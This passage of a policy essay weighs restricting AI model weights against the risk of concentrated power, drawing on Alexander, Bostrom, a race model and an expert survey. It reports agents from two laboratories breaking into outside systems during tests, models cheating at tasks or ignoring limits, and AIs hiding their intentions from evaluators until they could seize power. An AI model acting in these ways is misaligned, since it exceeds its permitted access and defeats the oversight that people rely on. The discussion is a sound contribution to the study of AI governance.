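His third measure could restrict open weights without banning them. If a test finds that a model can write working cyberattacks, a closed developer can still release it behind a classifier and monitor its users, but an open developer can do neither once people have the weights. The same rule might therefore allow the closed model and block the open one. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors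 (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the dispute). That is a fair concern about a company that sells closed models. But it would be strange to exempt a model from testing because its developer can't withdraw it. A writer for Tech Policy Press who calls a ban a terrible idea still wants official risk reviews to include open models. Amodei doesn't rule out that new training methods will make published models safer.

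### American policy since the letter

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. By 15 October, the administration had not added any Chinese developer to it in response to the distillation charges, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In late July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, had thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. At the time, Beijing was reportedly considering its own export restrictions, which might cover open weights.

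The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would help American open models compete. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the bill, listed by PolicySoup as *H.R. 10152*, on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. It would also publish an assessment of the leading models from foreign adversaries, covering censorship, data security and help with weapons. The bill lapses if it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January.

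On 20 November the two House committees recommended stronger measures that would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other businesses could still use the models. Uren thinks the best recommendation is to build a competitive American alternative, and he finds the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". Officials have also discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

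A general ban would be hard to enforce. A government can fine a bank or a cloud company for running a forbidden model, but it can't search every private computer, and a company may not know that a product it bought contains a renamed version of that model. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement such a ban. Being on the Entity List didn't stop Zhipu from releasing what US government testers called the most capable open model for hacking so far.

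Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious candidate because nobody can download them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that limits on chips have reduced Chinese companies' computing power but didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing highly competitive models. American policy has also been inconsistent. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November it began closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

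Chip controls affect power differently from a ban on weights. They leave the public free to use every published model, but make the next model harder to train, whether its developer plans to publish it or give it to an army. If they work, they also widen the lead of the American companies that already have the chips.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In August, the letter prompted Scott Alexander to return to the subject on Astral Codex Ten. He gives open weights more credit than he gave OpenAI's plan in 2015. If AI becomes as important as he expects, whether people own their AI or use it on a company's terms may depend on open weights. He thinks other routes to that independence exist, but they are fewer and harder.

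He has changed his mind since he and others objected to OpenAI's original openness. They didn't yet know how much AI would depend on computing power and large training runs. They expected it to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. He finds the current situation less frightening because most people with a copy can use the model but can't improve it. The careless Dr. Amoral of his earlier essay would need a data centre to do that.

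Still, he doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. Anyone can retrain a published model to hack or to ignore its safeguards, so nobody can make it permanently safe. But he is neutral on a ban for now, for two reasons.

The first concerns uncontrolled AI. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are safe and the open ones turn out not to be, people will have about six months to prepare, with help from stronger AI. If the closed models aren't safe either, open weights aren't the main problem.

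His second reason is political. He thinks voters and governments hate to prepare for a disaster but readily overreact after a small one. Campaigning for early action is slow and unpopular, so it makes sense only when the first disaster would come too late to serve as a warning. A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking doesn't, because although hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, the government would then ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. If defenders cope after all, which would shock him, people keep a valuable freedom.

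He applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first attack to kill two people instead of one would lead to the ban.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

A possible first warning came within two months. In late September and early October, hackers stole data on more than 67,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). They apparently used ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that lets AI search for weak points by itself.

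The attacks on Korean banks were not a clear case against open weights, because downloading weights may have played no part in them. The attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, probably through a reseller, and also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 (The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*). Customers withdrew more than 20 trillion won from the five largest banks in 11 days, and the banks responded with bigger security budgets and AI defences (The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026)). The US House committees called the attacks an early warning but recommended only limited bans. This limited response is weak evidence against Alexander, who expected panic after much greater damage, but it suggests that a warning has to be large and clearly connected to open weights before governments act on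 it.

Alexander himself gives the best counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt one while AI helps only a little. Going from making an attack twice as deadly to making it a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. Suppose attempts happen at random at a steady average rate.

| Average rate of attempts | Chance of no attempt if each doubling takes four months (three years in all) | Chance of no attempt if each doubling takes one month (nine months in all) |
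|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 22% | 69% |
| Two a year | 0.2% | 22% |

The rates are invented. The lower row represents Alexander's reply that AI will also make attacks more frequent. This lowers the chance of no warning considerably, but the chance remains large if AI improves quickly. The real chance would be higher, because a failed attempt, or one that nobody connects to AI, wouldn't alarm anyone. Alexander adds that hacking alone would probably get people's attention, though the Korean case makes that less certain.

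His step from one death to two also fits poisons and anthrax better than the contagious diseases Amodei worries about. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about ten cases. If each infects 1.1 others, it can keep growing until people become immune or change their behaviour. A small improvement could therefore turn a failed attack into a pandemic, with no mid-sized attack first to serve as a warning.

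A ban that followed a warning would stop only future releases, and only where governments enforced it. If the best open models came from China, an American ban wouldn't keep a Chinese company from publishing a stronger one. Amodei thinks the Chinese government might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too, but no such agreement exists yet.

Waiting for a disaster is therefore reasonable for most hacking, where the harm would be serious but recoverable, but it is a poor plan for contagious biology. In that case, it is better to test models before anyone publishes their weights and to withhold those that provide serious help. This is compatible with Alexander's position, since he accepts policies that are good on other grounds even if they happen to hurt open weights.

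### How far open models are behind

Alexander's argument about preparation depends on closed models' lead of about six months over open ones. On the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open models since January 2026 have reached a given score an average of four months after the best closed ones. The average gap at any one time was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

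*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So open models have been catching up at hacking, while the general gap has stayed about the same.

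One new model can change estimates of the American lead. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 to be the best open model yet at attacking software, but still far behind the leading American models. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House committees concluded that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. Their evidence comes from a competitor of Zhipu's, though it fits AISI's range.

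All these comparisons measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes known. Developers use their models internally before then, so open models are further behind the best existing AI than the measured gap. The closed developers' lead may also depend partly on which models they sell access to. Amodei says distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and distillation requires access to a closed model's answers.

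### Which concentrations open weights prevent

Open weights help most against a monopoly. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and that in August open models handled 60% of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter. That figure excludes companies that run models on their own computers. Open weights also let a customer become a competitor without paying for a full training run, as Anysphere did with Kimi.

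Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, objects that open models discourage investment in frontier models. A writer for the International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball has a financial interest in the matter, but the effect he describes could be real. In the earlier example, customers paid $50 billion more than it cost to serve them, which was enough for five developers to spend $10 billion each on training. If competition from free models cut that margin to $20 billion, only two could recover their training costs. Open weights might then increase competition in everyday AI while leaving fewer developers at the frontier.

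The protection also lasts only as long as somebody keeps publishing new weights. A company can keep its copy of Kimi K3 forever, but will probably want a better model in two years. The House committees note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Sharma compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with free weights creating a market for the Chinese services around them. Customers would be much safer with several publishers in different countries than with one, which is a good reason to support American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer.

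Open weights do little to change who owns capital, because a free model doesn't come with a share in the companies that profit from it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that the leading providers' advantage increasingly comes from things other than the weights, such as infrastructure, safety tools and the ability to improve products quickly. The letter is right that open weights spread cheap AI, but the gains it promises would go more to customers and start-ups than to people who live on wages.

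Open weights offer some protection against a single owner in a slow takeoff. Opposition parties, courts, newspapers and foreign governments would have capable AI that the owner couldn't switch off. An army could also build on a published model and inspect it for as long as it liked, so the army would depend less on a supplier that might have planted a hidden loyalty. But the publisher could also plant one, and outside inspectors might miss it.

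Publishing weights is less effective at stopping a head of state who commands his own forces. Forethought recommends that models refuse to help with a coup, but a government with the weights could train out that refusal, and it would need no contract with the developer. Open weights therefore remove a check on power, although few states today depend on a supplier's refusal. On balance, concern about a single owner of AI still favours publication while progress is slow, because publication gives independent AI to far more ordinary people than would-be dictators.

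Publishing weights would offer little protection in a rapid takeoff. If a four-month lead is enough for one group to overpower the others, a public model that is four months behind arrives too late. The lag would probably also grow, because publishers couldn't distil a developer's newest AI if the developer kept it for its own research. Even with identical weights, an owner with enough chips to run a million copies could do far more research than a university with enough to run a hundred.

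If a developer published the weights of an AI that could do most AI research, the main beneficiaries would be governments and companies with large data centres. They could immediately use it to compete in developing more advanced AI, while everyone else would lack the computing power to do so. Publication would also help any malicious or careless organisation with enough chips, and governments could not take the model back from it by passing a law later.

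## Weighing concentrated power against uncontrolled AI

A developer that keeps its weights private also keeps them from careless and hostile people, but everyone who needs the model then depends on the developer. The restriction is worthwhile if the danger it removes is greater than the danger it adds. Each danger has a probability and a harm, so the comparison comes down to a rule:

restrict if (fall in the chance of an uncontrolled-AI disaster × harm of the disaster) > (rise in the chance of lasting concentrated rule × harm of that rule)

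Suppose a restriction cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 7%, but raises the chance of lasting rule by a small group from 5% to 15%. Since the second change is 10 percentage points and the first is only 3, the restriction is worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than 3.3 times as bad as such rule. These figures are invented, and others would give very different answers.

| Fall in the chance of a disaster | Rise in the chance of lasting rule | When the restriction pays |
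|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10 points | If the disaster is more than 3.3 times as bad |
| 3 points | 1 point | If the disaster is more than a third as bad |
| 0.5 points | 10 points | If the disaster is more than 20 times as bad |
| 3 points | None, or a fall | Always |

Two people who agree that the disaster is ten times as bad as the dictatorship can therefore still disagree about a restriction, if one has the first row in mind and the other has the third. Even if uncontrolled AI is the worse outcome, restricting access is justified only if it makes that outcome less likely by enough to outweigh the added risk of dictatorship.

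The rule leaves out people who deliberately misuse AI that works as intended. If a restriction stops some of them, that also counts in its favour, while the benefits it withholds from everyone else count against it.

### Why permanence matters most

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that rule by a corporation "doesn't even weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of the human race. He would prefer constitutional government, but he pictures a ruler with a superintelligent adviser and enough wealth to distribute that nobody lacks anything. If extinction is 100 times as bad as living under such a ruler, the restriction in the first row is easily justified.

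The answer depends heavily on how long the ruler stays in power, which he doesn't say. Suppose people would otherwise have another million good years, and a dictatorship destroys half the value of every year it lasts. Extinction is then 40,000 times as bad as a 50-year dictatorship, but only twice as bad as one that lasts the whole million years. Because 2 is less than 3.3, the restriction does more harm than good in the second case. In this example, the balance shifts once the dictatorship lasts more than about 600,000 years.

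The quality of life under the dictatorship matters too. If a permanent dictatorship destroyed only a fifth of each year's value, extinction would still be five times as bad, and the restriction would be worthwhile. If life under it were worse than no life at all, the dictatorship would be worse than extinction. A short dictatorship could hardly be as bad as extinction unless it were horrifying, but a permanent one could be.

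All this assumes that future generations count as much as people alive now. Someone who cares only about people alive now would judge a 50-year dictatorship almost as harshly as a permanent one, because it would take up most of the life that many of them have left.

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost the support of people he needed. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.01%, the average would be 10,000 years. Forethought expects a drop of this kind because a ruler with capable AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. That would remove one cause of collapse, but foreign enemies and quarrels over the succession might remain, and there is no past example of a regime that faced neither.

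Losing control of an AI can also be temporary. If an AI damages a power grid before its operators shut it down, people can repair the grid. Comparing the worst case of one risk with an ordinary case of the other would be unfair, and Alexander comes close to doing this when he compares extinction with a company that might govern for a generation.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Alexander assumes that a human ruler is preferable to an AI that has escaped control. Davidson (2025), a co-author of Forethought's study of coups, leans toward the opposite view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He calls it a rough research note whose conclusions he holds with less confidence.

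He says that in the average case, current AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, and he thinks their training explains why. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers try to reward models only for good behaviour, and can watch them much more closely than a society can watch its members.

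Comparing an AI takeover with a human one requires comparing the character of the AIs and people who would seize power, rather than that of the average AI and the average person. If an AI seizes power, its training has failed badly, and since nobody knows what future systems will value, their values could vary more than people's do. AIs could therefore be better than people on average while the ones that seize power are worse. Suppose moral character had a score that followed a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

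Davidson presents this as a graph, then partly withdraws it. Whether an AI seizes power probably depends more on its willingness to cooperate and accept correction than on how good its aims are. Developers might give it decent aims but fail to teach it to accept correction, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

A person willing to seize the whole world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and people can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI with strange goals would not be. But a dictator who already has everything might behave better, since he has less to gain from mistreating anyone. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who took advice from AI could avoid them too.

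His most serious caveat is that future systems may spend most of their training completing tasks in automated environments, which reward productivity instead of kindness. Such a system might end up caring about well-organised code or staying on schedule, and use the future for something people would find worthless.

Several people argue this point in replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it. One commenter says that systems trained by trial and error often learn a different goal from the intended one. In one known case, an AI that should have learned to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. The commenter expects such mistakes to become harder to recognise as systems grow more complex. The commenter also thinks an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to mean extinction, because almost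 no competent human wants everyone dead. In the commenter's view, most of what people want, apart from food and shelter, is something from other people, even if it is only their fear.

Another commenter answers that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he'd had AI to replace everyone he disliked. The first commenter replies that even this would be very different from extinction, since the survivors could still change things later. That reply is strong unless the regime is permanent, in which case the survivors may have almost no chance of changing anything.

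Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to control AI. Another commenter argues that Davidson's view is plausible if good values are easy to instil and wrong if they are hard to instil. The difficulty affects both the chance and the harm on the left side of the rule. If control is hard, an AI is more likely to escape, and one that escapes is more likely to have aims that leave no room for people. If control is easy, both shrink, and a human dictator with obedient AI becomes the greater worry. Somebody who expects control to be hard therefore has two reasons to favour restriction, but both rest on that one belief and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

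### How openness tightens the race

Bostrom separates the control problem from what he calls the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever AI empowers uses it for the common good. Openness helps with part of the political problem, because it makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits, but it makes the control problem worse.

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them near the end of the race at about the same time. A careful leader in an open race could therefore lose its lead by accepting a delay or a slower system. With a long lead, it could accept a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, improve it, and use the time to negotiate limits that also bind its rivals.

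Openness would probably also bring advanced AI sooner. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so more openness would speed up other researchers more than them. Bostrom expects the speedup to be modest, and it has potential benefits. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, and an earlier superintelligence might save many of them or prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. These benefits matter more to someone who prioritizes people alive today.

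Even the political effect of openness is mixed. Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world in which one body at the top can settle global disputes. That body could be a dictator, or it could answer to everyone. Openness spreads power among more actors, which makes both rule by a small clique and a legitimate world agreement less likely. Such an agreement might be needed if a future weapon is cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against.

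In Bostrom's analysis, openness raises the chance of an uncontrolled-AI disaster and lowers the chance of lasting concentrated rule, and withholding research does the reverse. He doesn't estimate the size of either change. He was considering developers who publish their code and ideas as they work. A company that sells access to a finished model gives competitors much less, even if they can train their own models on its answers, so his analysis is a better argument for keeping research private than for limiting who may use the product.

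### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of an AI race. There are *n* teams, and the first to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

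Dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the gain from replacing the rival is *s* × *e*. Against this, the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting safety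 when the two effects balance:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, having more teams, more enmity or a smaller role for skill each reduces safety.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams can then be careful, while weak ones take more risks. In the third case, every team also knows the others' capabilities. The strongest team always wins, but its safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The two values are equal when *s* = Δ ÷ *e*. If the leader is more careful than that, the runner-up has an incentive to cut its safety and overtake.

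With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams greatly increases the risk here, and so does giving teams information about their own or their rivals' capabilities. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that two equally ignorant teams lack. Lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%.

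Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up on this basis, except in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to forget one another's capabilities.

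These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that every unit of safety slows a team down, that the first AI decides everything and that no government intervenes. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objects that teams need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. This is a good objection where failures are visible, since customers avoid unreliable products, but it is weaker for an AI that works well until it has the chance to misbehave.

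The model also connects the two dangers, because enmity is partly a fear of what a rival would do after winning. Developers who believe that a competitor would become a dictator have a high *e* and cut safety to prevent it. In the model's terms, OpenAI's founders added a team to the race, and their fear of a single owner is the kind that raises *e*. Checks that make any winner less able to rule alone would therefore protect people from the winner and also reduce the pressure to skip safety.

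Publishing research probably lowers μ too, although the paper doesn't discuss this. When everyone starts from the same code, teams' capabilities differ less, so recklessness has more influence on who wins. With five ignorant teams, lowering μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 60% to 80%. A rule that made developers announce their progress publicly could also increase the risk, by showing everyone how close the race was. Private reports to an inspector would avoid this as long as rivals didn't see them. But secrecy makes trust and agreements between teams harder, and these are among the most useful remedies in the model.

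All this supports having fewer teams at the frontier, less hostility between them and less sharing of the latest methods. It has very little bearing on customers, because someone who pays to use a model isn't one of the *n* teams.

### What happened inside closed laboratories in 2026

OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during its security evaluations. Limits on who could buy access, download weights or read the research would have changed almost nothing, because the laboratories would have run the same tests. Better isolation, closer monitoring and tighter limits on what the agents could reach would have been much more likely to prevent the break-ins.

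This affects the first quantity in the rule. Suppose that 7 of the 10 points in the original example come from what developers do inside their own laboratories, and 3 from everybody else. Even a perfect ban on public access would then lower the chance of a disaster only to 7%. If internal use accounts for 9 points, the ban removes just 1, and the disaster would have to be ten times as bad as lasting concentrated rule to justify the ban. A ban might even increase the internal share. A company that can't sell its newest model has more chips left for automating its own research, which could speed up the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

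But the incidents don't support publishing such a model's weights. A developer can shut down agents on computers it controls. If a hundred other organisations ran the same model, each could make the same mistake, and nobody could shut down all their agents. Smaller operators might not notice or report a break-in, so the known cases may overstate the share of incidents that happen at large companies.

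None of these break-ins was the kind of disaster the rule is concerned with. They show that a loss of control can begin inside a closed laboratory, but not how likely it is to end in catastrophe. They are a reason to restrict what developers do with their own systems, but justifying limits on the public requires separate evidence that outsiders would add to the danger.

### How 272 experts rated the dangers

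*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to compare AI risks. It surveyed 272 participants from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Of these participants, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

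For each of 24 risks, the participants who knew the subject spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
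|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI that pursues unintended goals) | About 17% | 9% |

The experts put power centralisation close to the most feared technical dangers. Its 95% confidence interval is 12% to 25%, which overlaps heavily with the 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. One participant called centralisation perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

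Putting these percentages into the rule would be a mistake. The dangerous capabilities category includes abilities that criminals or armies might use, so it doesn't measure uncontrolled AI. The misalignment category comes closer. The power centralisation category includes unequal distribution of AI's benefits, which is far milder than lasting rule by a few people.

"Catastrophic" also covers outcomes as different as a loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths and a permanent authoritarian regime. Saeri and colleagues admit that a permanent regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Permanence matters most in comparing the harms, but the scale doesn't measure it separately. The 2030 time limit also excludes much of what people fear from more advanced AI.

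The survey's participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts take both dangers seriously than of how large either danger is.

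Applying the rule also requires an estimate of how much a restriction changes each chance, and the survey didn't ask about restrictions. The closest evidence is from its second scenario, where the estimates for all 24 risks fell, including power centralisation by about 7 points and misalignment by about 8. This suggests that the experts thought safety could improve without more concentrated power. But each expert could imagine a different set of measures, and some may have assumed that sensible policies reduce every risk.

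Their answers about responsibility are more useful for deciding whom to restrict. For nearly every risk, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments. They considered the public and ordinary users the most vulnerable and assigned them at most moderate responsibility. These answers fit the incidents of 2026 and favour rules for developers over limits on the people who use their products.

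### Narrow limits tied to measured dangers

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a post on the blog Windows On Theory, makes a detailed case for restricting AI as little as possible. Its author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity. The post describes a choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Some dangers call for keeping AI in fewer hands and others for spreading it, so reducing one can make another worse. The author accepts restrictions that address "specific measurable risks" but opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers.

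How this applies depends on the danger. In computer security, the author expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features sell better, and hospitals can't afford to have experts watch their networks all night. Cheap AI could help with both, so helping defenders matters at least as much as blocking attackers. For biological weapons, the balance is less clear. Models should refuse to help, but open models will eventually give the same advice, so refusals mainly allow time to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders, outbreak detection and vaccine production.

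The essay bases its view of uncontrolled AI on how current models fail. A model may cheat at its task or ignore an obvious limit in order to finish, but its misbehavior is usually connected to what somebody asked for. It doesn't normally pretend to cooperate while pursuing an unrelated plan of its own. As long as this holds, one AI can monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire, and people should see warning signs before anything worse happens.

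The author also thinks secrecy can make AI less safe, because millions of users notice failures that a closed laboratory might miss. The author disagrees that the strongest models are too risky for the public and should be reserved for their developers and the security services, arguing that those groups would put them to the riskiest uses of all. If a model is reliable enough to help run an army or train its successor, its makers should be able to build a version safe enough to share. Monitoring can deter misuse as well as block it. A North Korean agent has little reason not to try if the only risk is a refusal, but may hold back if the attempt could expose the whole operation.

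Pausing AI development would restrict the developers themselves, but the author thinks this has dangers too. If companies had to stop training new models but could still sell old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. A long pause could also lock in today's leaders, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the countries that had already tested a bomb, and intrusive checks could give inspectors a great deal of power. The author still thinks a verified pause is worth considering.

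The best reply to the case for narrow limits is that some dangers may become measurable too late. The essay concedes that tests for deception will get harder as models become better at recognising when they are being tested. If a model first shows a hidden aim when it is strong enough to act on it, a rule that restricts models only after their danger has been measured would not restrict it in time. Alexander argued similarly in 2015 that testing a weak AI reveals little about a much stronger one. A small chance of permanent harm, even if nobody can measure it precisely, can outweigh a large and well-documented chance of harm that people could recover from.

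The essay also applies its standard unevenly. Its main reason for opposing broad restrictions is the risk of permanent rule by a small group, but that is as hypothetical as a takeover by AI, and nobody has measured either risk. The best defence is that a restriction narrows access immediately and with certainty, while its effect on uncontrolled AI is usually a guess. But it is also a guess that narrower access would lead to lasting rule.

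The reply is strongest for published weights, which nobody can recall, and weakest for access through a service. Developers could therefore be required to put a model through much stricter tests before publishing its weights than before selling access to it. Suppose this requirement lowered the chance of an uncontrolled-AI disaster by 1 percentage point but raised the chance of lasting concentrated rule by only 0.2 points, because the public could still use the model. The requirement would then be worth imposing unless concentrated rule were more than five times as bad as the disaster, which even Davidson does not claim.
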